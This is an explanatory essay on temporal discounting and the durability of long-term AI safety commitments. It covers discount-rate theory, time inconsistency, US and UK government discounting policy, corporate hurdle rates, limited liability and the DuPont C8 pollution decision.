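# Temporal discounting and the durability of long-term AI safety commitments

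## What is discounting, and how does it undo long-term promises?

Temporal discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. People do it when they choose a smaller payment today over a larger one next year. Firms and governments do it with a formula when they compare money spent now with returns or damage decades away. Discounting matters for AI safety because safety measures take money and time now, while much of the harm they could prevent may come years later and fall on people other than those who pay.

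This problem most concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each of these three has published a safety framework, a policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. In the framework, the developer promises that when a model reaches a certain level of capability, it will pay for certain protections or hold the model back. Whether it keeps that promise depends partly on how the people responsible weigh the future when the time comes to act.

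### Discount rates and discount factors

The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a decision-maker marks down a future cost or benefit to compare it with one today. The discount factor is the fraction of full value that remains after t years, which is 1/(1 + r)^t at a yearly rate of r. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, defines the factor as the most consumption worth giving up today to gain one unit at the later date. If that amount is 0.55 units, the discount factor is 0.55.

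Suppose an AI system is certain to do $1 billion of damage. The table gives the most a decision-maker would pay today to prevent the damage.

| Yearly discount rate | Damage in 5 years | Damage in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $906 million | $552 million |
| 7% | $713 million | $131 million |
| 12% | $567 million | $33 million |

A loss five years away has a present value about 1.6 times as high at a 2% discount rate as at 12%. For a loss thirty years away, the ratio is more than sixteen, because the discount compounds each year. If the loss has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, its expected present value falls to a tenth. Someone using a 12% rate would therefore spend at most about $3.3 million to remove a 10% risk of losing a billion dollars in thirty years.

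Firms usually apply discounting through a hurdle rate, the lowest expected yearly return they will accept on an investment. Governments use a social discount rate to compare public costs and benefits that occur at different times.

### Four reasons for counting the future at less

Two decision-makers can use the same discount rate for different reasons. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the experimental evidence, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time preference" only for wanting utility sooner rather than later, and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, written for British officials who appraise public spending, adds 0.5% a year for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growing wealth to reach a single rate of 3.5%.

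Pure time preference means giving a harm less weight only because it comes later. Many economists have regarded it as a defect. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, quotes the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who thought that the factor for remoteness "should, in short, always be unity", with an allowance only for uncertainty, but added that no human mind works this way. Frederick and colleagues judge the philosopher Derek Parfit's defence of pure time preference to be the best. He argued that a person shares fewer hopes, plans and loves with their distant future self than with the person they will be tomorrow, and so may reasonably care less about that distant self. Even if this justifies saving less for one's own pension, it does little to justify discounting a harm to others, because they are separate people whether the harm comes sooner or later.

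Expected wealth is a more defensible reason. An extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so if later generations are richer, the same loss will hurt them less. The Treasury assumes that consumption per head grows by 2% a year and that each 1% of growth lowers the value of an extra pound by about 1%. After thirty years, people would be about 81% richer, and an extra pound would be worth about 55% as much to them. This matches the 2% row of the table without assuming any impatience. The argument reverses if people expect to become poorer, which a severe enough AI disaster could cause. It also applies only to money, so it doesn't justify giving a death less weight because it happens in 2056.

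The third reason is uncertainty, since the harm may never come. That uncertainty belongs in the probability estimate. A planner who multiplies the damage by one in ten and then raises the discount rate "because the risk is speculative" has counted the same doubt twice. Uncertainty and impatience are hard to separate in experiments. Frederick and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which 82% of respondents preferred 100 florins immediately to 110 florins in a month. When the researchers offered another group a 50% chance of each sum, only 39% chose the earlier one. Much of what looked like impatience in the first group was probably a preference for certainty.

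The last reason people discount the future is that they may not be there to see it. The Scottish economist John Rae observed in 1834 that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals", because they might not live to enjoy what they saved. HM Treasury makes a similar allowance for society as a whole, which it calls catastrophic risk. The effect can be much larger for an office-holder. A minister or chief executive with a 20% chance of leaving each year has about a 33% chance of still being in post after five years, and about a 0.1% chance after thirty. If she cares only about what happens while she is in office, she will act as though her discount rate were 25%, however patient she is in private life. But the harm doesn't shrink when she leaves, and it falls on her successor and the public.

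### How a plan can reverse itself

None of these reasons for discounting is enough to make a planner break a promise. Constant discounting, also called exponential discounting, applies the same rate to every year. As long as the facts and the rate stay the same, a plan that looks worthwhile in advance still looks worthwhile when its date arrives. A high constant rate leads a planner to reject many long-term measures at the outset, but not to approve a measure and then drop it.

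Under hyperbolic discounting, the discount rate is high over short delays and low over long ones. The standard illustration is a person who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, even though the extra wait is one day in both cases. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, found the same pattern in six hungry pigeons. Pecking one key gave a bird two seconds of access to food, and pecking the other gave it four seconds but came four seconds later. When the smaller meal was available almost at once, all six birds chose it. As the experimenters lengthened both delays by the same amount, every bird switched to the larger meal. When they shortened the delays again, four birds went back to the smaller meal and two stayed with the larger.

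Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) uses a simpler version that economists call quasi-hyperbolic. It gives the present a weight of 1 and later years weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Here δ is an ordinary yearly discount factor, and β is an extra factor applied equally to all future years, which represents present bias when it is below 1.

Suppose a planner with a β of 0.7 and no other discounting is considering a safety measure that costs 10 next year and yields 12 the year after. Today both amounts are in the future and count at 70%, so the measure is worth 0.7 × 12 − 0.7 × 10 = +1.4, and the planner approves it. A year later the cost is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit still counts at 70%. The measure is now worth 0.7 × 12 − 10 = −1.6, so the planner cancels it, despite having learned nothing new. With these amounts, any β below about 0.83 produces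 the reversal. A planner with a constant discount rate of 7% would value the measure at +1.1 today and +1.2 next year, and would carry it out.

The outcome depends on whether the planner foresees the reversal. A planner who doesn't will approve the measure for next year, postpone it when the time comes, and sincerely approve it for the year after that. One who does has a reason to restrict her later choices. In the example, she would accept a loss of up to 1.4 today to make the measure irrevocable, and a penalty of more than 1.6, imposed at the moment of cancellation, would be enough to stop her from cancelling. People do choose such constraints. Frederick and colleagues report an experiment with executive students at MIT who had to write three papers and could set their own deadlines, with a fine of 1% of the grade for each day late. Many saw the problem and set early dates, although they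 could have made all three papers due at the end of the term. But they underestimated it. Few spaced the dates evenly, and those who didn't did worse in the course than students with evenly spaced deadlines.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to boards and ministries, because the evidence is strongest for individuals, small sums and short delays. When Frederick and colleagues compared estimates across many studies, discount rates fell as the horizon lengthened, but the fall disappeared once they left out studies with horizons of a year or less (the correlation between rate and horizon was −0.0026). Most studies also find that people discount large amounts less than small ones, and losses less than gains. In one, respondents asked for a return equivalent to 139% a year to wait for $15 but only 29% to wait for $3,000. A billion-dollar loss in thirty years is far from the choices in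 those experiments. Present bias is a well-supported reason to expect delay when a cost is due this quarter, but a much weaker explanation of how institutions treat the 2050s.

### Time inconsistency without impatience

A plan is time-inconsistent when it is best at the time it is made but no longer looks best, to the planner or a successor, when it is due to be carried out. Present bias is one cause, but Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that perfectly patient planners can also make time-inconsistent plans.

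One of their examples is a flood plain. The government doesn't want anyone to build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. People would stay away if they believed this, but they can see that once the houses stand, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build, and the army engineers then put up the dams and levees. The government has done what was best in the circumstances at each step, yet the result is worse than if a law had prohibited the houses. Patents raise a similar problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but if the government allowed this, there would be fewer inventions.

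In the two-period version of the model, a policymaker who decides afresh in the second period picks whatever is best given what people have already done. The best plan from the start also counts how the second-period policy affects what people do in the first period, because they act on what they expect. By the second period those actions are in the past, so the policymaker no longer counts that effect. The two policies coincide only if expectations don't affect early actions or those actions make no difference to welfare. Kydland and Prescott state that the failure is "not due to myopia". The policymaker takes the entire future into account, but nothing makes later policymakers consider how their choices shaped earlier behaviour. The failure doesn't require a conflict of interests either, since Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the result holds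 even in a society of identical households.

An AI regulator could face the same problem as the government in the flood plain example. Suppose it announces that no model may go on sale if it fails a safety test. A developer then spends several billion dollars on a model that narrowly fails, and hospitals and firms are waiting to use it. At that point, granting a waiver may be the better choice on the merits. But a developer that expects the waiver will spend less on passing the test.

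A long-term promise can also be undone when a new office-holder applies a different discount rate. Frederick and colleagues note that preferences can be inconsistent even when discounting is constant at every date, if the rate changes between dates. In the table above, $1 billion of damage in thirty years counts as $131 million today at 7%, so a chief executive using that rate would pay $100 million for a programme certain to prevent it. A successor who applies 12% values the same damage at $33 million and closes the programme, although neither executive is present-biased.

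Dropping a promise because of new evidence is different from dropping it because of discounting. If a safeguard turns out to be useless, abandoning it is good judgement, and the original plan may have allowed for it. But outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart, because anyone who wants to get out of a promise has a motive to conclude that circumstances have changed.

### Grades of commitment

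A binding mechanism makes it costly, slow or legally impossible for those who made a commitment, or their successors, to break it. Commitments fall into five grades, ranked roughly by how hard they are to undo.

| Grade | Example | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | A chief executive tells reporters that the company will not release a dangerous model | The speaker changes course |
| Published policy | A safety framework | The company issues a new version |
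| Contract or charter | A safety clause in an investment agreement, or in the company's founding document | The parties agree to drop it, or those with power over the charter amend it |
| Statute | A law that requires safety tests before release | A legislature repeals it by ordinary majority |
| Constitutional rule | A duty to future generations in a national constitution | A special procedure, such as a two-thirds vote or a referendum |

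Entrenchment means making a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law, and it usually takes the form of the last grade. Safety frameworks belong to the second grade, where whoever made the promise can also rewrite it, as Anthropic has done with its own framework.

Laibson gives two reasons why a person cannot easily use a contract to bind their later self. First, the later self can renegotiate, and the other party has little reason to refuse because it loses nothing by releasing them from the contract. Second, American courts will generally enforce damages that reflect a real loss to the other party, but not a penalty meant to deter a breach, such as the penalty of 1.6 in the worked example. A safety promise therefore holds better as a contract when the other party would itself suffer from a breach and could prove how much, which is rarely true of harms that are decades away and spread over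 the public.

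## What discount rates do governments use for distant harms?

Before a government builds a flood barrier or passes a safety rule, its officials usually compare costs due now with benefits spread over decades. The social discount rate they use can determine whether the benefits outweigh the costs. American regulators use rates of 3% and 7%, which reflect what savers and investors earn. The British Treasury announced in September 2026 that it would move from 3.5% to 3%. The Treasury builds its rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who wrote about saving in 1928.

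### The Ramsey formula

Suppose a government wants the largest total of wellbeing over time, and gives wellbeing t years ahead a weight of e^(−δt). Here δ is the yearly rate of pure time preference (Laibson used the same letter for a yearly discount factor). Because an extra pound does less for richer people, it also loses about μ% of its value each time consumption rises by 1%. If consumption per head grows at a rate of g, that value falls at a rate of μg. A pound in year t is therefore worth e^(−δt) × e^(−μgt) of a pound today, and the two rates add up:

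r = δ + μg

In words, the discount rate equals pure time preference plus the response of marginal value to wealth multiplied by growth.

The term μ also measures how much a planner minds inequality. With a μ of 1, an extra pound does twice as much good for someone with half the income, and with a μ of 2 it does four times as much. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends a μ of 1.25, at which the extra pound does 2.4 times as much good. If later generations will be richer, a planner with a higher μ will ask the present generation to give up less for them.

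### Stern and Nordhaus

Public dispute over the formula began in 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern called for immediate deep cuts in emissions in a review of climate change for the British government. William Nordhaus of Yale University replied in 2007 that Stern's conclusion depended on his discount rate, and that cuts should start small and become steeper later.

| | δ | μ | g | Discount rate | Value today of a $1 billion loss in 100 years |
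|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 million |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | about 5.5% | $4.7 million |

Stern discounts future harms at 1.4% a year and Nordhaus at 5.5%, so Stern would pay about fifty times as much to prevent the same loss a century from now. Most of the gap comes from how rich they expected later generations to be and how much they thought that should count. Pure time preference (δ) accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between them, though people often describe the disagreement as one about fairness to future generations. If Nordhaus had used Stern's δ and kept his own values for the rest, his rate would still have been 4.1%.

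They also disagreed about where the numbers should come from. Nordhaus chose δ and μ together so that the resulting rate matched the returns people earn on capital. He argued that if ordinary investments return 5.5% and a climate project returns 1.4%, a government can do more for future generations by making the ordinary investments and leaving them the proceeds. Stern thought that market returns mostly reflect how living people provide for themselves, so they can't be used to determine what those people owe to others. Nordhaus's argument also depends on somebody keeping the proceeds intact for a century, and long-term promises of that kind are hard to keep. British officials used a rate based on private returns until 2003, when HM Treasury switched to the Ramsey approach.

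### Should later people count for less?

Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and put it down to weakness of imagination. The usual argument for his view is impartiality, which holds that a person's date of birth, like their race or sex, is no reason to give their interests less weight. Derek Parfit defended a person's right to care less about their own distant future self but rejected the same discount on other people. He and several other philosophers compared time with space, arguing that a death doesn't matter less because it happens a thousand miles away, so it is hard to see why a distance in years should make a difference. Someone who accepts this can still discount money, because the growth term remains.

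*Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) gives the most direct defence of discounting other people's lives. Lloyd imagines a person in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. The first will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the second will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people he asked thought she should stop the first. Lloyd calls the view behind this answer Robust Temporalism. It holds that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, and that we are therefore sometimes obliged to save the smaller number.

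Many philosophers believe that we have special obligations to our families, friends and compatriots that we don't have to strangers, and Lloyd suggests that people close to us in time stand in a similar relation. A person can have duties only about events that she can still influence. The woman in the bunker and the residents of the first town in five days' time can influence nearly all the same events. By the time the second missile strikes, seventy years of those events will be in the past. So she shares a moral burden with the first town that she doesn't share with the second, and Lloyd thinks that this could give her a stronger duty to the first town.

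He replies to the comparison with space that two people alive at the same future date share this burden with her to the same degree wherever they live, so the argument gives her no reason to save a neighbour before a foreigner. He also doubts that weak imagination explains the bunker case. It may explain why people neglect their own old age, but there is little reason to picture 5,000 strangers more vividly than 6,000 very similar strangers who live later.

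These replies leave the view tenable but don't establish it. Lloyd concedes that he can't yet define the "degree of overlap" on which his argument depends, and his evidence about the bunker comes from conversations. The survey evidence he cites is mixed. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64% of respondents called a pollution death next year and one a century from now equally bad, but the median respondent judged saving 100 lives now equal to saving 324 a century from now. The bunker case also supports only a small discount, since a pure time preference of 0.27% a year is enough to make 5,000 deaths now outweigh 6,000 in seventy years.

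Lloyd defends discounting but rejects a constant rate. At 1.5% a year, one death today would outweigh a billion deaths about 1,400 years from now, and he finds any result of that kind extremely implausible. He therefore wants the weight given to future deaths to level off above zero, since we owe everyone some duty of rescue. But this kind of discounting is time-inconsistent, because a planner's duty can switch from preventing the larger, later harm to preventing the smaller, earlier one as the dates approach. Lloyd accepts this and concludes that someone who foresees the switch has a moral reason to make a binding commitment now.

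At the rates governments use, the dispute over pure time preference matters less than its prominence suggests. The Treasury sets this preference at 0.5% a year, which reduces the weight given to a harm by 14% if it is thirty years away and by 39% if it is a century away.

### Extinction as a reason to discount

Stern's δ of 0.1% accounted for the chance that humanity will have died out before a benefit arrives, not for impatience. If that chance is h in each year, the probability that anyone is there to benefit after t years is about e^(−ht). At 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century. Multiplying a benefit by this probability has the same effect as adding h to the discount rate, which gives r = δ + h + μg.

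The Treasury allows 1% a year for catastrophic risk, a figure it calls L. It has never meant L as a literal chance of extinction, which at 1% a year would leave humanity a 37% chance of surviving the century. Freeman and Groom write that L mixes extinction, individual deaths and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". They would keep the 1%, but on the grounds that most public projects bring the most benefit when the economy is doing well and people need it least.

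Freeman and Groom subtract 0.5 percentage points from the discount rate for the risk of a deep slump that people would survive, because secure benefits are more valuable if they might arrive when people are poor. A risk of extinction raises the rate instead, and an AI disaster could be of either kind.

Adding the chance of extinction to the discount rate makes sense only for projects that don't affect that chance. At a rate of 2% before any allowance for extinction, a benefit of £1 million a year for ever is worth £50 million. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the rate to 3% and lowers the value to about £33 million. A measure that removed the risk would therefore raise the value of every such benefit by half, but an official who treated the standard rate as fixed would miss this gain.

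### Why the rate falls with distance

Governments don't know what the right discount rate will be over a century. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that this uncertainty alone is a reason to use lower rates for later years. Suppose the true rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal chances, and never changes. To find the expected present value of a future pound, a planner has to average the two discount factors, not the rates themselves, which would give 4%. The table does this with continuous discounting, in which a rate of r leaves a fraction e^(−rt) of the pound's value after t years.

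| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 30 | 0.741 | 0.122 | 0.432 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% |

If the true discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, a pound received in a century has an expected present value of about £0.18. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% case, because at 7% the pound is worth almost nothing today. Discounting at a flat 4% gives £0.018, about a tenth of the correct average.

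The argument for a declining rate depends on the rate staying high or low for a long time. If it changed at random each year, the good and bad years would largely cancel out, leaving little reason for a decline. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs were too small and short-lived to lower the rate much. Only the possibility that growth settles into a different long-run pattern justified a larger drop, of about 0.75 percentage points over a century.

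A declining schedule can also make a government reverse its own plans. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026) set the yearly rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. Suppose a project costs £100 million in year 31 and brings £250 million in year 60. Discounted to today, the cost is worth £34.6 million and the benefit £36.7 million, so the project passes. When year 31 arrives, the benefit is only 29 years away, so officials discount it at 3.5%. It is then worth £92 million, less than the £100 million cost, and the project fails. A higher rate would be justified if officials had learned by then that growth was going to be high, but a schedule that restarts at each appraisal produces the reversal even if they have learned nothing new.

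### American and British practice

Experts on discounting agree more than the debate over climate change suggests. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 of them. The median recommended rate for risk-free benefits was 2%, which more than three-quarters of the experts found acceptable. A 2015 version of the paper reported a mean of 2.27% and recommendations ranging from 0 to 10%, although more than 90% of respondents could accept a rate between 1% and 3%. Most respondents didn't follow the simple Ramsey formula. Freeman and Groom helped run the survey, so their later advice to the Treasury is not independent confirmation of it.

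In the United States, federal regulators follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In the 2003 version, OMB told agencies to use 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on private investment. It also let them test a lower rate when a rule had important effects on later generations. After a peer review and public comment, the Biden administration replaced both rates with 2% in 2023. OMB (2023) planned to update the estimate every three years, beginning in 2026.

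The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 by Executive Order 14192 and reinstated the 2003 circular, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the environmental monitoring group EDGI. OMB (2026) issued new discount rates in March but stated that they were for decisions such as whether to lease or buy and did not apply to regulatory analysis. Cordes (2026), one of the 2023 revision's eight peer reviewers, still argues in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that a revision was justified, with some caveats.

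The reversal also affected disaster prevention. In its *BRIC April 30 2026 Webinar* (2026), the consultancy Tidal Basin told applicants for federal hazard-mitigation grants that the discount rate was back at 7% and that their projects would have to show "stronger, more immediate benefits".

Britain moved towards lower rates in the same period. Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review* traces the review to complaints that the rate "unfairly undermines" long-term schemes. Freeman and Groom reported on 30 June 2026. They lowered expected growth from 2% to 1.5%, raised μ from 1 to 1.25, kept pure time preference at 0.5% and subtracted 0.5 points for rare disasters. This gave a rate of 1.875%. After comparing it with bond yields, survey answers and foreign guidelines, they settled on 2%, plus a 1% allowance for risk, for a total of 3%. They proposed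 that the yearly rate fall to 2.5% after 30 years and 2.25% after 75.

They also proposed a much lower rate for what they call social insurance, meaning public measures that are most valuable when society is in severe trouble, such as preparing for a pandemic or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. The rate for these measures would start at 1.5% and fall to 1% and then 0.75%. The table shows the present value, in millions, of a guaranteed loss of 1 billion under each set of rates.

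| Rates | Loss in 30 years | Loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| US circular of 2003, at 7% | 131 | 1.2 |
| US circular of 2003, at 3% | 412 | 52 |
| US circular of 2023, at a constant 2% | 552 | 138 |
| UK guidance of February 2026 | 356 | 51 |
| UK review, standard projects | 412 | 78 |
| UK review, social insurance | 640 | 339 |

In September the Treasury announced that it would adopt the 3% rate, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters. EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) reports that the Treasury published its full response on 28 October and updated its guidance the same day, although the notice of the update gave no details. By then Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and a new chancellor, John Healey, whose first budget the Cyprus Mail covered in *Chancellor offers billions of pounds of help for households* (2026). The review continued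 through the change of leadership, but the same party remained in power, and the lower rate suited a government that wanted to invest more.

Both countries' rates are published policy, the second of the five grades of commitment, and the next government can change them without a vote of the legislature. For a loss thirty years away, the American reversal cut the amount a regulator could justify spending on prevention by between 25% and 76%, even though the loss itself had not changed. A safety rule can therefore pass a cost-benefit test under one administration and fail it under the next.

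### AI catastrophe in official appraisal

A discount rate matters only if somebody carries out an appraisal. Circular A-4 covers US federal agencies' regulations, and the Green Book covers British public investment, policy and regulation. Where a government leaves safeguards to the developers' own safety frameworks, neither document requires an official to put a value on the harm.

If a British department did appraise an AI safety law, the February guidance would give it little help with catastrophe. HM Treasury describes L as an allowance for "unpredictable risks that are not normally included in appraisal". This allowance reduces the weight given to the future, but the guidance has no matching entry for the benefit of preventing a catastrophe. The guidance discounts effects on health and life at 1.5%, on the ground that an extra year of life is worth no less to richer people. A death thirty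 years away therefore keeps 64% of its weight, compared with 36% for a financial loss. For projects that run beyond fifty years, officials must also repeat the calculation without pure time preference, a test that the Treasury credits to Stern.

Freeman and Groom's social insurance rate seems well suited to AI safety. Their summary doesn't mention AI, but a capacity to contain a dangerous system would provide benefits in the same circumstances as their pandemic example. For benefits thirty years away, a department could justify spending about 55% more on this capacity than at the standard rate. The department would need the Treasury's agreement, which the reviewers would reserve for exceptional cases.

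The reviewers don't think any standard rate can deal with the worst outcomes. For projects that could change the growth of the whole economy, they want officials to assess the effects on welfare directly. For risks of extinction or other irreversible change, they recommend real options analysis, which puts a value on keeping a choice open. Delaying a dangerous step means giving up some benefits now, but it lets a government learn more before doing something it can't undo. The Ramsey formula leaves out the value of that learning. It also assumes a path for growth, which AI might alter. If AI raised growth to 5% a year, the reviewers' own values would give a rate of 6.25% before the allowance for risk. A financial loss in the 2050s would then count for far less than it does now, on the assumption that everything else had gone well.

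Some critics think people worried about AI want to avoid appraisal altogether. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that longtermists, who give priority to the far future, in effect set the discount rate at zero and so can't weigh extinction against climate change, pandemics or the benefits of AI. Asking them to make these comparisons is fair, but rejecting pure time preference doesn't mean a rate of zero, as Stern's 1.4% shows. CEPS also treats the chance that a harm never happens as a reason for discounting, although that uncertainty belongs in the estimate of the harm's probability.

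The choice of discount rate matters less for nearer dangers. For a disaster ten years away, using a rate of 2% instead of 7% multiplies the present value of preventing it by about 1.6. Estimating its probability at 10% instead of 1% multiplies that value by ten, and officials can't use the discount rate to determine which estimate is right.

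## How do firms weigh harms that lie decades ahead?

When no government official assesses a distant harm from AI, developers use their own calculations to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Firms usually discount future harms at higher rates than governments do. They also tend to count only the part of a harm they expect to pay for, which can reduce the weight they give it as much as the discount rate does.

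### The rates firms use

*A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies’ Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (Poterba and Summers, 1995) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to the chief executives of the Fortune 1000 companies in the autumn of 1990. The 228 who answered gave an average hurdle rate of 12.2% a year after inflation. Shareholders had earned about 7% a year since the mid-1920s, and holders of corporate bonds less than 2%. Fewer than a quarter of the companies replied, and executives who worried about short-sightedness may have been the most likely to do so.

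None of the usual financial measures of a firm's riskiness predicted its hurdle rate. Within a single firm, the highest and lowest rates were 11.2 percentage points apart on average. The few executives who explained the difference said that strategic projects, such as entering a new market, got the low rates. So managers can apply a low rate to a project when they think it is important enough.

For *Corporate Discount Rates* (2023), Gormsen and Huber and their assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from transcripts of managers' quarterly conference calls with investors from 2002 to 2021, and extracted figures for about 2,500 firms in 20 countries. Their later summary, *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), puts the average discount rate 3 percentage points above the cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require. In the United States, the gap grew from 3 points in 2002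 to 5 in 2020, mainly because the cost of capital fell and firms were slow to lower their discount rates. Most firms change their discount rate less than once every five years. A one-point increase in the gap lowers a firm's investment rate by 0.9 points.

Firms can set high hurdle rates for reasons other than impatience. Gormsen and Huber found that many firms leave head-office costs out of a project's forecast and raise the rate to compensate. Among firms that count all their overhead, the average rate was much closer to the cost of capital, though still above it. Market power also contributes, because a firm with few competitors can turn down good projects without losing much profit. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, argue that the extra return firms require reflects the value of waiting. A firm that puts off building a factory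 can still build it later, when it knows more about demand. This reasoning fits safety measures less well, since a plant that puts off installing a filter keeps polluting while it waits.

Some managers may also raise the discount rate because they expect their staff to exaggerate, and Poterba and Summers point out that this unintentionally penalises long projects. Suppose staff overstate every benefit by 10%, and the firm responds by adding about two percentage points to its discount rate. That cancels the exaggeration for a benefit five years away. For a benefit thirty years away, it cuts the overstated figure by 44%, so the firm values the benefit at 62% of what it should. A safety programme with distant benefits would be undervalued in the same way, even if everyone involved cared about the long term.

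### Are listed firms short-sighted?

Many finance chiefs say they would give up long-term value to improve their next set of accounts. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed executives at 401 firms in late 2003 for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, and 78% said they would sacrifice economic value to report smoother earnings. In the working-paper version, 55% said they would avoid starting a very valuable project if it meant missing the quarter's earnings target. The executives described their sacrifices as small or moderate, and most thought they were choosing the lesser evil because a missed target can send the share price down sharply. Only about one in ten of those approached took part, and their answers may not match what they do.

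Bailey, Bérubé and colleagues (2014) found similar pressure in a survey for the consultancy McKinsey and the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, both of which were promoting longer horizons at the time. Of the executives and directors who replied, 79% felt the most pressure to deliver results within two years, though 73% thought their companies should plan at least three years ahead.

A stock-market listing may add to this pressure. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American firms with similar private firms. The data on private firms came from a new database covering around 300,000 firm-years between 2001 and 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist's *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*. The listed firms invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share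 prices react strongly to earnings news. The comparison assumes that closely held private firms face less short-term pressure. Firms also choose whether to list, so those that do may differ in ways the data don't capture.

Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, and Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, doubt that short-termism is widespread. Economists have worried about it since at least 1985, as Asker and colleagues note. If firms had been passing up good long-term projects all that time, their profits should have suffered, but American corporate profits have stayed high. Investors also pay high prices for companies that are losing money, which makes sense only if they value profits many years away. Poterba and Summers's survey of chief executives gives the sceptics some support. In it, 81% of respondents said they had never passed up a profitable project for fear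 of the stock market, and only 24% thought their firm's horizon had become shorter over the previous ten years.

Both sides may be right, since a firm can trim a project to meet this quarter's target and still follow a ten-year plan. But the sceptics' evidence concerns firms' own future profits, so we can learn little from it about how they weigh harm to other people. Companies that leave some of their costs to others would also tend to have high profits. An AI developer may accept years of losses to build better models and earn more later, yet give little weight to damage that the public would bear.

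### Why harm to others shrinks further

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A firm that cares only about profit counts such a cost to the extent that it expects to pay compensation or fines, or to lose business. Suppose a decision today will cause $1 billion of damage to the public in fifteen years. The firm discounts at 12% and sees a 25% chance that a court or regulator will make it pay. The table also assumes that the firm will have only $400 million to pay with, and that its chief executive, who has a 20% chance of leaving each year, cares only about what happens while she is in post.

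| What the decision-maker counts | Weight today |
|---|---|
| The whole harm, at a social discount rate of 2% | $743 million |
| The whole harm, at the firm's 12% | $183 million |
| Only a 25% chance of paying for it | $46 million |
| Only what the firm will be able to pay | $18 million |
| Only a payment during the chief executive's term | $0.6 million |

The firm would spend $46 million, about a sixteenth of what society would be willing to spend to prevent the harm. Limited assets and a short term in office reduce the firm's spending much further.

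The 12% rate is hard to justify for a legal bill, even from the shareholders' point of view. Investors require a high return on a risky project partly because it may do badly when the rest of the economy does. Court-awarded damages depend much less on the state of the economy, so finance theory suggests discounting them at close to the rate on government debt. At 4%, a 25% chance of paying $1 billion in fifteen years has a present value of $139 million, about three times as much as at 12%. A firm that applies its usual hurdle rate to future lawsuits therefore neglects the interests of its shareholders as well as those of the public.

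The fall from $46 million to $18 million is an example of the judgment-proof problem, which the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If a disaster has probability p and would cause harm H, a company that is certain to be sued should expect to pay pH. But if its assets A are smaller than H, it expects to pay only pA. A company worth $500 billion would lose the same amount in a disaster that costs the public $1 trillion as in one that costs $10 trillion. It has some financial reason to make either disaster less likely, though not enough, and no financial reason to pay for a safeguard that would limit the damage to $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion. A long delay makes the problem worse, because the company may have failed or paid out its assets as dividends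 before anyone sues.

The last row of the table understates the incentive for executives who own shares. The share price falls as soon as investors expect a claim, which may be years before the company pays, so an executive with a large holding has a reason to care about harms that surface after she leaves. She has this incentive only if investors know about the harm.

### DuPont and C8

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) use internal documents that emerged in lawsuits against DuPont, an American chemical company, to quantify one such decision. DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By the end of the 1970s, its staff knew that C8 was toxic and built up in the body. In 1984, they found it in the tap water of nearby communities.

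Senior managers met in May of that year to consider three options. They could stop using C8, keep using it but build an incinerator to cut the pollution, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but they carried on as before, and DuPont later more than doubled its production.

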